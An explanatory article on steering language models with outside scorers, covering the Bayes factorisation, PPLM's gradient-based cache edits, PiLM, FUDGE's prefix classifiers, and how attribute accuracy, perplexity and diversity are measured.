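# Gradient-free steering of language models with attribute classifiers and CLIP scores

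## Steering a language model with an outside score

Steering a language model means influencing the text it generates without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. One family of methods uses a scorer, an outside function that rates text for an attribute such as topic, positive sentiment or absence of toxicity. The ratings determine which words or drafts are kept. Much of the early work used GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that continued a user's text but did not reliably follow instructions. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) steered GPT-2 with PPLM, a method that uses gradients from a small classifier. Later methods did not use gradients. CLIP, a model that rates how well a text fits an image, can similarly guide a language model in prompt inversion, the search for a prompt that makes an image generator reproduce a given picture.

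### How a language model generates text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the prefix, meaning the text so far, it computes one raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. A program then picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text $x$ of $n$ tokens is the product of these steps:

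$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

A language model outputs a list of probabilities for the next token, and the program running it then picks one. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of procedures for picking tokens, describes greedy search, which always takes the most probable token and tends to produce repetitive text, and top-k sampling, which draws at random from the k most probable tokens. Steering also happens at this stage, since the program can change the model's probabilities before it picks a token.

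An attribute classifier takes a text and returns $p(a \mid x)$, the probability that text $x$ has attribute $a$. Developers usually train one on labelled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. The classifier can be tiny, as in PPLM, where classifiers with about a thousand parameters per attribute steer a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters. For topics, Dathathri and colleagues used lists of words instead of a trained classifier.

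### The Bayes factorisation and control strength

Call the model to be steered the base model. The aim is to sample from $p(x \mid a)$: the texts the base model would generate, in the same proportions, if it generated only texts with attribute $a$. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(x \mid a) = \frac{p(x)\, p(a \mid x)}{p(a)} \;\propto\; p(x)\, p(a \mid x)$$

The denominator $p(a)$ is the share of the base model's texts that have the attribute. It is the same for every $x$, so it only rescales the result. The numerator multiplies the language model's $p(x)$, which favours fluent text, by the classifier's $p(a \mid x)$, which favours text with the attribute. Both models already exist, so nobody has to train a new one for each attribute.

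In practice people want to adjust how much the classifier counts. An exponent $\lambda$, the control strength, does this:

$$p_\lambda(x) \;\propto\; p(x)\, p(a \mid x)^{\lambda}$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the classifier drops out and the base model returns. At $\lambda = 1$ the formula is Bayes' rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model could generate only three sentences and that the attribute is positive sentiment:

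| Sentence | Base model | Classifier | Steered, λ = 1 | Steered, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The soup came at noon. | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| The soup was fine. | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| The soup was a marvel. | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.62 |

Under Bayes' rule, the neutral sentence keeps a quarter of the probability because the base model assigns it such a high probability. A strength of 3 reduces its share to almost zero. Strengths above 1 are appealing in practice because the base model's probabilities for long texts differ by many orders of magnitude, while a classifier's output may only range from 0.1 to 0.9. However, these strengths no longer have the Bayesian justification. Yang and Klein (2021), whose method *FUDGE* adjusts next-token probabilities with a classifier, discuss a closely related change, multiplying the classifier's logits by a constant. They note that it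 is a trivial way to strengthen control but departs from the factorisation, and they chose not to use it.

### Why the product is out of reach for whole texts

The sum is easy to compute over three sentences, but GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about $10^{94}$ possible texts of just twenty tokens. Computing $p(a)$ exactly would mean running the classifier on every one of them.

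Rejection sampling avoids the sum. It draws a complete text from the base model, keeps it with probability $p(a \mid x)$ and otherwise tries again. The texts it keeps follow $p(x \mid a)$ exactly, but each one takes $1/p(a)$ drafts on average. In Dathathri and colleagues' topic test, human annotators judged 11.1% of unsteered GPT-2 passages to be on topic, which would mean about nine drafts for each one kept. Rarer attributes require many more drafts. Yang and Klein gave GPT-2 the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and had it complete the couplet. A completion needed the right metre, a rhyme and a sentence ending, and GPT-2's success rate was zero.

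The other way out is to apply Bayes' rule at each token:

$$p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1}, a) \;\propto\; p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})\; p(a \mid x_{1:i})$$

Now the normalising sum runs only over the vocabulary. Multiplying the base model's next-token probabilities by a scorer's output and renormalising is called reweighting. The factor $p(a \mid x_{1:i})$ is the probability that the *finished* text will have the attribute, estimated from an unfinished one, and a classifier trained only on whole reviews has not been trained to estimate this. With perfect estimates and a strength of 1, the token-by-token procedure would reproduce $p(x \mid a)$ exactly. At other strengths, even perfect estimates would not make it match $p_\lambda(x)$, because the normalising constants from each step no longer cancel.

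### What "gradient-free" means, and who has access to what

A gradient lists how much the score would change for a small change in each of a network's internal numbers. Backpropagation computes the gradient by working backwards through the network from the score. PPLM runs backpropagation while generating text and uses the gradient to shift the base model's hidden states, which are the intermediate values the network computes from the prefix.

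A steering method is gradient-free if it needs no backpropagation through the base model during generation. The scorer may still be trained with gradients, and usually is. The definition also does not depend on which scorer a method uses. Dathathri and colleagues note that PPLM's classifier provides both a direction in which to shift the hidden states and a score for ranking finished samples. Ranking alone is gradient-free, even though this classifier reads the base model's hidden states.

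So it helps to sort methods by the access they need as well:

- Hidden states and gradients. PPLM belongs here, and in practice it requires a copy of the base model's weights.
- Next-token probabilities. Reweighting needs these and nothing deeper. Yang and Klein's FUDGE works from the output logits alone, though its classifier must split text into the same tokens as the base model.
- Finished samples only. The scorer sees complete drafts. The simplest such method is best-of-n, which draws n drafts and keeps the one with the highest rating.

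Anyone running an open-weight model has all of this. A user of a closed commercial model normally gets finished samples and, for some models, limited access to the probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page, the API can return up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position with their log probabilities, add a bias between −100 and 100 to chosen tokens' logits, and generate up to 128 completions per request, though support varies by model. Twenty candidates are few for reweighting (FUDGE considers 200 at each step), and steering this way would require a new request for roughly every token.

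The strongest models don't provide even log probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove log-probability settings from their requests unless they turn reasoning off, which some smaller GPT-6 models allow but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface to the Claude models that ignores requests for log probabilities and token biases. It also returns exactly one completion per request, so best-of-n through that interface requires sending the same request n times. Google provides log probabilities for at least one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and explains how to get them in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. Still, a method that has to work across current commercial models should assume access only to finished samples.

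### Fine-tuning and instructions as alternatives

Fine-tuning continues training on text that has the attribute. It doesn't slow generation, but Wang and colleagues point to the computation it requires for models with tens of billions of parameters. Yang and Klein add that the model also learns whatever else distinguishes the new training text, which is hard to separate from the attribute. Writing an instruction takes almost no work and needs no scorer, but the model must be able to follow instructions, and Wang and colleagues note that small changes in wording can shift the results considerably. Steering with a scorer moves the extra computation to generation time, for scoring or additional drafts, but it lets users change the attribute without modifying the base model and set the strength as a number.

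### Measuring whether steering worked

Attribute accuracy is the share of outputs that a classifier assigns to the intended class. The classifier should be external, meaning different from the scorer used for steering, because otherwise a method gets credit for exploiting its own scorer's mistakes. Dathathri and colleagues steered with a sentiment classifier trained on one set of film reviews and measured accuracy with another trained on a different set. Even so, the external classifier put 52.2% of *unsteered* GPT-2 samples in the target class, while human annotators put 19.3% there. Much of the gap probably comes from neutral text. A two-class classifier must choose one of its classes, so it assigns neutral text to the target class about half the time, whereas the annotators could answer "neither".

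External classifiers also give different scores to the same text. Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, reran twelve systems under shared conditions and scored sentiment with three classifiers. For GeDi, a system that uses a second language model as its scorer, the three gave 95.0%, 97.6% and 81.0%. The classifier that gave 81.0% had missed 27% of the examples in one class when tested on labelled reviews. Lorandi and Belz therefore average the three scores, which reduces the effect of errors specific to one classifier but not of errors that all three share.

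Human rating is closer to what people care about, but it is expensive, so samples are small. Dathathri and colleagues generated 45 passages for each of two sentiments. Annotators rated each passage's fluency from 1 to 5 and judged the attribute by comparing passages in pairs, with a majority vote of three annotators deciding each pair. A system's score in such comparisons depends on what it is compared with, so percentages from different human studies are hardly comparable. The full version of PPLM scored 73.7% for sentiment when annotators compared it with its own stripped-down variants, and 61.1% against a reweighting baseline.

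Perplexity is the usual automatic stand-in for fluency. A separate language model $M$ reads the output $S$, of length $|S|$, and

$$\mathrm{PPL}(S) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{|S|} \ln p_M(S)\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that $M$ was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexity measures how predictable the text is to $M$. Lower is supposed to be better, but in Yang and Klein's couplet test Shakespeare's own lines had a perplexity of 333.8, against 44.3 for GPT-2's. Predictable text can also be poor. In Lorandi and Belz's topic test, CTRL, a model trained from scratch to respond to control codes, had the lowest perplexity, 17.9, but its output was by far the most repetitive.

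One attempted repair is SLOR, which subtracts the log probability that the tokens would have without any context, $p_u(S)$, so that rare words do not count against a text:

$$\mathrm{SLOR}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\left(\ln p_M(S) - \ln p_u(S)\right)$$

The choice of measure affects how the systems rank. Lorandi and Belz found a rank correlation of only 0.39 between the two measures across all the sentiment systems, though it rose to 0.97 without the two large models that worked from written prompts. CTRL also came first on SLOR, so switching to SLOR does not solve the problem of repetition.

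Distinct-n measures repetition by dividing the number of different n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens or words) by the total. "The cat saw the dog" has four different words out of five, so its distinct-1 is 0.8. In the topic test, CTRL's distinct-3 was 8.5%, while every other system reached at least 59%. However, random words would also score high. In the sentiment test, DExperts, a system that contrasts two fine-tuned models, had the highest distinct-1, but its attribute accuracy was 50.4%, no better than guessing. Distinct-n also falls as the amount of text grows, because common words recur. Dathathri and colleagues note that CTRL's higher diversity scores in their own comparison came from having fewer samples.

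The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far steering has moved the output distribution $q$ from the base model's distribution $p$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_x q(x) \ln \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

It is zero only when the two are identical. In the soup example it is 0.44 at strength 1 and 1.34 at strength 3. The connection with control strength is exact: of all possible distributions, $p_\lambda$ is the one that maximises

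$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_q[\ln p(a \mid x)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

So $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between a better rating and distance from the base model. Even perfect steering creates some distance. If an attribute is either present or absent, and one in a hundred of the base model's texts has it, perfect steering has a divergence of $\ln 100$, about 4.6. A low divergence may therefore mean careful steering or no steering, and a high one may mean a rare attribute or ruined text. The formula also requires the base model's probabilities, which users of closed models usually cannot get.

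## PPLM: steering with gradients from a classifier

Dathathri and colleagues developed PPLM at Uber AI to avoid repeatedly sampling whole texts until one has the desired attribute. Before generating each token, PPLM adjusts the base model's internal state to make words that fit the attribute more likely.

### One generation step

GPT-2 is a transformer, a network that processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value, and later tokens depend on earlier ones only through these vectors. Programs keep them in a cache to avoid reprocessing the whole prefix for each new token. Call the cache at step $t$ $H_t$. Since the prefix affects the rest of the text only through $H_t$, a change to $H_t$ is enough to steer everything that follows. PPLM adds a correction $\Delta H_t$, which starts at zero, and generates a token like this:

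1. The base model runs forward and produces its ordinary next-token distribution $p_{t+1}$. The attribute model, PPLM's scorer, computes $\log p(a \mid x)$ from the base model's outputs.
2. Backpropagation gives $v$, the gradient of that score with respect to the correction, and the program moves the correction in the direction of $v$ to raise the score:

$$\Delta H_t \leftarrow \Delta H_t + \alpha\, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert^{\gamma}}$$

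3. The program repeats the update, three times per token for topics and ten times for sentiment.
4. The base model runs forward again with the corrected cache $H_t + \Delta H_t$ and produces a modified distribution $\tilde p_{t+1}$.
5. The program combines the two distributions and draws the next token from the ten most probable candidates.

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\gamma$ sets how strongly PPLM normalises the gradient. At $\gamma = 1$, every step has length $\alpha$, regardless of the gradient's size.

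Following only the attribute's gradient soon ruins the text. Uber's *Controlling Text Generation with Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), a plain-language account of the method, gives the example of a model optimised for positivity alone, which can produce "great great great great great". PPLM has two safeguards. The first is a KL term in the quantity that step 2 optimises, with a weight of 0.01, which penalises the modified distribution for moving away from the original. The second is the combination in step 5, a weighted geometric mean:

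$$x_{t+1} \sim \frac{1}{\beta}\, \tilde p_{t+1}^{\,g}\; p_{t+1}^{\,1-g}$$

The constant $\beta$ makes the probabilities sum to one, and Dathathri and colleagues found that values of $g$ from 0.8 to 0.95 work well. Suppose the correction raises one token's probability from one in a thousand to 0.1, and another's from one in a billion to 0.1. With $g = 0.9$, the first token gets 0.063 and the second 0.016 before rescaling. So the original model still has some influence over tokens it gave a tiny probability, but it can't rule them out.

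PPLM's design comes from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, which samples from a distribution by following its gradient, adding random noise and rejecting some of the moves. PPLM omits the noise and the rejection step, so its texts are not guaranteed to follow $p(x \mid a)$. Users set the control strength through the step size and the number of updates. With the prefix "The potato" and the topic science, a step size of 0.01 gave a passage about researchers and genetically modified crops. At 0.05, the text collapsed into repetitions of the word "experiment". Dathathri and colleagues could prevent this by lowering the step size or by stopping the updates after the first 20 tokens.

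### The two attribute models

For topics, the attribute model is a plain word list, or bag of words. The list for space has 18 entries, including "planet", "orbit" and "astronaut". The score is the log of the total probability that the base model gives to the listed words $w_i$ as the next token:

$$\log p(a \mid x) = \log \sum_{i} p_{t+1}[w_i]$$

The gradient makes related words more likely as well as the listed ones, because it changes the hidden states behind the whole distribution. In one science sample, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before "laws", the first listed word in the text. A listed word only has to appear now and then, so for topics the program divides the gradient by the largest gradient norm so far, which makes the updates smaller when a listed word is unlikely to fit. It also changes only the cache entries for the latest five tokens, which gave more fluent passages.

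Sentiment is harder to capture in a list, so its attribute model is a single-layer classifier, called a discriminator. It takes the base model's final hidden states, averaged over all tokens, and outputs a probability for each class. Dathathri and colleagues trained it on film-review sentences with five grades of sentiment.

The discriminator's input depends on the next token, but choosing a token is a discrete step that gradients cannot pass through. PPLM therefore feeds the model the average of all the tokens' input vectors, weighted by their probabilities. This gives a biased estimate of the next state, but gradients can pass through it.

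### What ranking and gradients each contributed

To separate the effect of the gradients from that of ranking finished drafts, Dathathri and colleagues compared four versions of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters. The versions with ranking generated ten drafts at a time, discarded repetitive ones and kept those that the attribute model rated highest. The topic test covered seven topics and 20 opening phrases, with 420 passages per version. Human annotators judged the attribute and rated fluency from 1 to 5:

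| Version | On topic | Fluency | Right sentiment | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Ranking only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Gradients only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Both | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

For sentiment, ranking alone did as well as gradients and produced more fluent text. For topics it achieved almost nothing. Dathathri and colleagues explain the difference by base rates: ranking can only choose among texts that the base model happens to generate, and GPT-2 generates negative sentences fairly often. The separate results for each sentiment, and for a third discriminator trained to recognise clickbait, largely fit this explanation:

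| Attribute | Base model | Ranking only | Gradients only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 34.8% | 54.8% | 37.8% | 72.6% |
| Positive | 3.7% | 28.1% | 41.5% | 74.8% |
| Clickbait | 36.3% | 48.9% | 33.3% | 60.7% |

When the attribute was common, ranking helped and gradients alone did little or nothing. For positive sentiment, which was rare, gradients did better. Combining the two worked best in all three cases because gradients make suitable drafts more frequent among those being ranked.

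But base rates don't fully explain the results. GPT-2 produced positive text less often than text on any of the seven topics (whose rates ranged from 4.4% for the military to 24.4% for science), yet ranking still raised the positive share by 24 points. One reason is that the program kept only the best of ten drafts in the sentiment test, but the best three in the topic test. Ten drafts contain 1.1 on-topic drafts on average, so even a perfect scorer could have filled only about 37% of the three places with on-topic text.

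The result, 15.8%, was well below that ceiling, so the bag of words was probably also a poor way to rank finished drafts. The legal list, for example, includes "file", "family" and "will", which appear in many kinds of text. The sentiment discriminator did much better. If 3.7% of drafts are positive, about 31% of batches of ten contain at least one, and ranking with the discriminator reached 28.1%. These figures are rough, with 45 passages per sentiment, but they suggest that the quality of the scorer and the number of drafts generated for each one kept matter as much as the base rate.

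In the sentiment test, gradients also lowered the human fluency rating from 3.54 to 2.79, even though perplexity barely changed, at 42.1 without gradients and 41.8 with them.

The full version of PPLM performed well against models trained for control. It scored higher than CTRL, which has more than four times as many parameters, on topic (56.0% to 50.0%) but lower on sentiment (70.0% to 76.7%). When Lorandi and Belz re-tested PPLM using several classifiers to score its output, it averaged 73.8% for sentiment and 72.1% for topic.

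### An early test of reweighting

Dathathri and colleagues also tried reweighting, under its older name of weighted decoding. It reached 35.7% on topic and 18.9% on sentiment, compared with 47.8% and 61.1% for full PPLM. They concluded that shifting the model's hidden states works better than shifting its output probabilities directly.

"Plug and Play Language Models" tests a crude form of reweighting token probabilities and calls it a weak baseline. For topics, this baseline multiplied the probability of every word on the topic's list by 11 and sampled from the top five tokens. A listed word with a probability of 0.0001 rises to about 0.001, which will rarely get it into the top five. The method doesn't boost related words that aren't on the list.

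For sentiment, the baseline multiplied each candidate token's probability by the discriminator's output at a control strength of 1. The discriminator averages over all tokens, so in a 20-token text the candidate supplies only a twentieth of its input, and most candidates must have received nearly the same score. The discriminator was also trained on labelled sentences, not on the openings of unfinished texts. The baseline's 18.9% is almost the same as the rate for unsteered GPT-2. The baseline was also compared with a version of PPLM that ranked ten drafts. Even so, it did better on some topics: 63.3% of its legal passages were on topic, against 40.6% for full PPLM in the four-way test.

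A follow-up, *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models* (Madotto, Ishii and colleagues, 2020), removed the ranking advantage by giving every method the same ranking of ten drafts. It compared PPLM with weighted decoding on DialoGPT, a GPT-2-style model trained on Reddit conversations, and PPLM still did better. Annotators found no significant difference in attribute between weighted decoding and unsteered DialoGPT. In preliminary tests, replies from weighted decoding had resembled the classifier's training data more than the conversation. The weighted decoding was again a simple word-level scheme. Neither study tried a classifier trained to forecast the attribute from a prefix, which Yang and Klein built for FUDGE.

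### The toxicity test

To reduce toxicity, Dathathri and colleagues trained a single-layer classifier on labelled internet comments and moved the cache away from toxicity, without ranking. Four volunteers labelled 50 passages per prompt before and after steering. Three prompts were ordinary words for groups of people:

| Prompt | GPT-2 | With PPLM | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Asians" | 10% | 6% | 0.23 |
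| "Jews" | 12% | 4% | 0.07 |
| "Blacks" | 8% | 10% | 0.36 |
| Ten adversarial prompts | 63.6% | 4.6% | below 0.001 |

The adversarial prompts were strings of mostly unrelated words that an optimisation program had found to make GPT-2 produce racist text. With these prompts, steering reduced the number of toxic passages from 318 out of 500 to 23. With the three ordinary prompts, the total fell from 15 out of 150 to 10, but the change was not statistically significant for any of them, and the count for "Blacks" rose from four to five.

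The large effect may be partly due to the prompts' fragility. An optimised string relies on exactly how GPT-2 processes it, so almost any disturbance of the hidden states might make it less effective. A comparison with random changes of the same size would have tested this, but the published results do not include one. For everyday prompts, the test was too small to show whether PPLM helps.

### Why PPLM was expensive

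*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023), which describes a later reweighting method, estimates that PPLM needs four times the computation of the base model. This estimate is for one update and counts the backward pass as two forward passes, plus one forward pass before it and one after. By the same count, $m$ updates take the equivalent of $3m + 1$ forward passes per token, or 10 for the topic settings and 31 for the sentiment settings.

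Measured slowdowns were even larger. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) reports that the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, took 0.060 seconds per token on its own and 3.116 seconds with PPLM at ten updates, about 52 times as long. *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation* (2022) reports that PPLM took about 80 minutes to generate 50 samples, using 30 updates per token. In Lorandi and Belz's tests, PPLM took 37.4 seconds per text for sentiment and 11.7 seconds for topic, a ratio close to that of ten updates to three. Llama 2, with about 200 times as many parameters, took 1.9 seconds to generate a text from a written instruction.

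Because PPLM depends on hidden states, each new base model needs a new discriminator, and the many existing classifiers that take plain text cannot be used. *FAST* (2022) applied PPLM to BART, a model with a separate encoder and decoder, and had to train new classifiers on a network that shared BART's vocabulary. It also avoided beam search, which tracks several continuations at once, because PPLM was already so slow.

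### Removing backpropagation from generation

To avoid PPLM's slow generation at inference time, Madotto and colleagues used it in advance to write sample dialogues with each attribute, then trained adapters on them. Adapters are small modules inserted between the layers of the unchanged model, and they added less than 1.5% to its parameters per attribute. Generation with the adapters took 0.123 seconds per token, compared with 148.5 seconds for PPLM on the same graphics card. An external classifier detected the intended attribute in 70.0% of the adapters' replies, compared with 49.5% of PPLM's. However, the adapters' replies used a narrower vocabulary, with a distinct-1 of 0.17 compared with 0.24 for PPLM.

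Yang, Ma and Cheng (2024), in *Plug-in Language Model*, kept PPLM's idea of editing the cache but dealt with the choice of scorer and the speed separately. The first version of their method, PiLM-RL, uses reinforcement learning. In the sentiment setting, it pauses every ten tokens and samples 100 possible continuations of ten tokens each. An ordinary text classifier rates them, with a penalty for high perplexity. The program then changes the cache to make the better-rated continuations more likely, using the estimate

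$$\nabla \bar R \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} R(\tau^i)\, \nabla \log p(\tau^i)$$

where $\tau^i$ is a sampled continuation together with its prefix, $R$ is its rating and $N = 100$. No gradient passes through the scorer, so any tool that outputs a number will do. Backpropagation through the base model remains.

The second version, PiLM-Controller, removes that as well. While PiLM-RL runs, the researchers record the cache before and after each change. They then train a two-layer regression network to predict the changed cache from the original. During generation this network, the Controller, replaces both the sampling and the backpropagation, which makes the method gradient-free in the sense used here, although it still needs access to the cache. The results on GPT-2 medium, with an external classifier judging sentiment, were:

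| Method | Seconds for 50 tokens | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.39 | 45% | 55% |
| PPLM | 60.55 | 79% | 58% |
| PiLM-RL | 21.39 | 99% | 97% |
| PiLM-Controller | 2.20 | 93% | 98% |

Judging whole continuations seems to have kept the text fluent. When PiLM-RL looked only one token ahead, it produced the target sentiment every time, but perplexity rose to 124.8. With five tokens, perplexity fell to 12.9, and it still produced the target sentiment 95% of the time.

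The improvement in control was much smaller in human judgments than in classifier scores. In pairwise comparisons of sentiment, annotators preferred PiLM-RL 34% of the time and PPLM 33%, and called the rest ties. The Controller did better, at 42% against PPLM's 32%. On toxic prompts, the Controller and PPLM both had an average toxicity score of 0.22, compared with 0.28 for unsteered GPT-2.

The Controller also did not work reliably on a larger model. On Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, it raised positive sentiment from 57% to 91% but negative sentiment only from 43% to 53%. PiLM-RL reached 88% for negative sentiment. The chat version of the same model, which can follow instructions, scored 97% and 95% when simply told which sentiment to express.

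Researchers have continued to look for ways to edit hidden states with less computation. The method in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) changes the cached keys and values once instead of at every token, mainly to get small models to reason step by step. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) describes adding a vector to the last hidden state before the output layer. Like PiLM, this method can use ratings from an outside scorer that has no usable gradient. Both methods work only if the user can change the model's internals.

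## Reweighting the next token with a classifier's forecast

The reweighting baselines that lost to PPLM rated each candidate word by what it added to the text so far. Yang and Klein's FUDGE (Future Discriminators for Generation) also multiplies each word's probability by a rating, but its rating comes from a classifier that estimates, from an unfinished text, how likely the finished text is to have the attribute. A word can therefore get a high rating because of what tends to follow it. For example, one sample on the topic of space describes "a mysterious ship" that would land on Earth. The topic's word list included "Earth" but not "ship".

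### One generation step

FUDGE generates a token like this:

1. The base model computes its logits for the next token, and the program keeps the 200 most probable tokens.
2. The program appends each of these candidates to the prefix, and the classifier estimates $p(a \mid x_{1:i})$ for each extended prefix.
3. The program adds the logarithm of each estimate to the candidate's logit, which amounts to multiplying the probabilities, and renormalises.
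4. It draws the next token from the new distribution.

Suppose the prefix is "The soup was", the attribute is positive sentiment and there are only four candidates. With invented numbers:

| Next word | Base model | Forecast | Product | Steered, λ = 1 | Steered, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| hot | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.150 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| bland | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
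| delicious | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

Dividing the products by their sum, 0.335, gives the steered probabilities. At strength 1, "hot" leads because the base model gives it three times the probability of "delicious". At strength 2, the program squares the forecasts, and "delicious" leads with a probability of about 0.50.

### Labels for unfinished texts

Yang and Klein start with finished, labeled texts. They turn each text of $n$ tokens into $n$ training examples, one for each prefix, and give every prefix the label of the finished text. For example, the positive review "The soup was cold but superb" produces the positive example "The soup was cold".

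An opening that sounds like a complaint can occur in both positive and negative reviews, so it appears in training with both labels. A classifier trained with the usual log loss does best if it outputs the share of reviews with that opening that are positive. If 20 out of 100 are positive, the loss is lowest at 0.20, which is the forecast used for reweighting.

### Why a true forecast gives exact samples

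Let $V(x_{1:i})$ be the true probability that the base model, continuing from $x_{1:i}$ without any steering, produces a text with the attribute. The probability before a word is the average of the probabilities after it, weighted by how likely each word is:

$$V(x_{1:i-1}) = \sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{1:i-1})\, V(x_{1:i-1}, v)$$

The right-hand side is also the sum by which reweighting divides. In the soup example it is 0.335, so about a third of the base model's continuations of "The soup was" would end up positive. Each steered token therefore has the probability

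$$q(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1}) = p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})\, \frac{V(x_{1:i})}{V(x_{1:i-1})}$$

When these are multiplied over a whole text, each intermediate $V$ appears once in a numerator and once in the next denominator, so it cancels. Only the last and the first remain:

$$q(x) = p(x)\, \frac{V(x_{1:n})}{V(\varnothing)} = \frac{p(x)\, p(a \mid x)}{p(a)} = p(x \mid a)$$

If the classifier's forecasts were exact and the strength were 1, FUDGE would generate each text with the same probability as rejection sampling, without discarding any drafts.

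At other strengths the cancellation fails. In the soup example, the divisor at strength 2 is 0.182, but cancellation would require $0.335^2$, or 0.112. Exact sampling at strength 2 would need the expected square of the finished text's score, which differs from the square of the expected score.

The difference matters most for an attribute that a finished text either has or lacks. Its score is 1 or 0, so squaring the score changes nothing, and the correct distribution is the same at strengths 1 and 2. But squaring the forecasts at every token raises the probability of "delicious" from 0.28 to 0.50. A high strength therefore favours words that make the attribute likely early over words that leave it uncertain.

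Nobody can compute $V$ exactly for a real language model, because the sum over possible continuations has exponentially many terms, as *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) points out. A program could sample continuations and count those with the attribute, but this is slow, and the estimates vary widely when the attribute is rare. Training a classifier moves most of the work to before generation, but each attribute needs its own classifier.

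### Couplets, topics and formal translations

For the Shakespeare couplets, which GPT-2 alone never completed correctly, Yang and Klein trained separate classifiers for metre, rhyme and sentence ending. All three were LSTMs, small recurrent networks that process text token by token. To make the training texts, Yang and Klein took stretches of roughly 10 to 30 syllables from 10 million samples generated by GPT-2 medium and removed up to ten syllables from the end of each stretch. The classifiers for rhyme and sentence ending also received the number of syllables left. During generation, the program added the three classifiers' log probabilities to the logits, assuming that the requirements are roughly independent.

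FUDGE succeeded in 44% of cases, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned GPT-2 and none for PPLM. Shakespeare's own lines succeeded only 45% of the time, because the automatic checker rejected loose rhymes and words missing from its pronouncing dictionary. One FUDGE line that had to rhyme with "fear" ends "That's pretty clear". After seven syllables, "clear" would have come too early, so FUDGE chose "pretty" first. Another classifier rated the grammaticality of FUDGE's output at 0.44, compared with 0.52 for unsteered GPT-2.

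PPLM probably failed more because of its classifiers than because of its use of gradients. Those classifiers worked from GPT-2's last hidden layer and predicted metre and rhyme very poorly, whereas FUDGE's classifiers worked directly from the text.

The topic test followed the design of PPLM's, with passages of 80 tokens. Here the classifier takes a prefix and a word, and predicts whether the word will appear later. Requiring every word on a topic's list would be absurd, so Yang and Klein imagine drawing about four words at random from a list of $N$ and requiring only those. On average this adds the following to each candidate's logit, with $\lambda = 4$:

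$$\frac{\lambda}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \log p(w_j \text{ appears later} \mid x_{1:i})$$

This is a heuristic. Averaging logarithms is not the same as averaging probabilities, so the exactness argument does not cover it.

To avoid rewarding a method for repeating the list, Yang and Klein counted words from a second, hidden list that held a close relative of each original word. FUDGE averaged 0.59 different hidden words per passage. Annotators also compared it with each alternative in pairs:

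| Alternative | Hidden words per passage | On topic (FUDGE) | Fluency (FUDGE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.22 | 16% (78%) | 4.11 (4.30) |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 0.28 | 24% (76%) | 3.95 (4.22) |
| Word-level reweighting | 0.14 | 49% (75%) | 2.50 (4.21) |
| PPLM without ranking | 0.48 | 45% (74%) | 4.05 (4.16) |

Word-level reweighting added a fixed bonus to the logit of every listed word and often just repeated the list. FUDGE has the same access to the base model, so its improvement comes from the forecast. This undercuts Dathathri and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from their own weak baseline, that shifting hidden states works better than shifting output probabilities. The result does not show that FUDGE beats full PPLM, which also ranks ten drafts.

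FUDGE generated all 420 passages in 15 minutes on one graphics card, or about 0.027 seconds per token, while PPLM took a few hours. Raising $\lambda$ from 4 to 8 increased the number of hidden words to 0.76 per passage but also raised perplexity from 40.7 to 56.5.

The third test was translation from informal Spanish conversation into more formal English. The formality classifier needed only labelled English sentences, with no formal translations to learn from. Yang and Klein measured accuracy with BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with human references, and formality with a classifier trained on a different subject area:

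| System | Formality | BLEU | Formality, fine-tuned translator | BLEU, fine-tuned translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator alone | 0.45 | 16.98 | 0.41 | 22.03 |
| FUDGE | 0.51 | 17.96 | 0.48 | 22.18 |
| Translator, then style rewriting | 0.96 | 7.87 | 0.97 | 9.63 |

The rewriting model made nearly everything formal but lost much of the meaning. FUDGE preserved the meaning but raised formality by only six or seven points, and often just corrected punctuation or capitalization.

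An exact sampler would have completed every couplet correctly, because the checker determines unambiguously which lines qualify. FUDGE completed 44% correctly, far more than the alternatives but still well short of 100%. Later methods address several reasons for such a gap.

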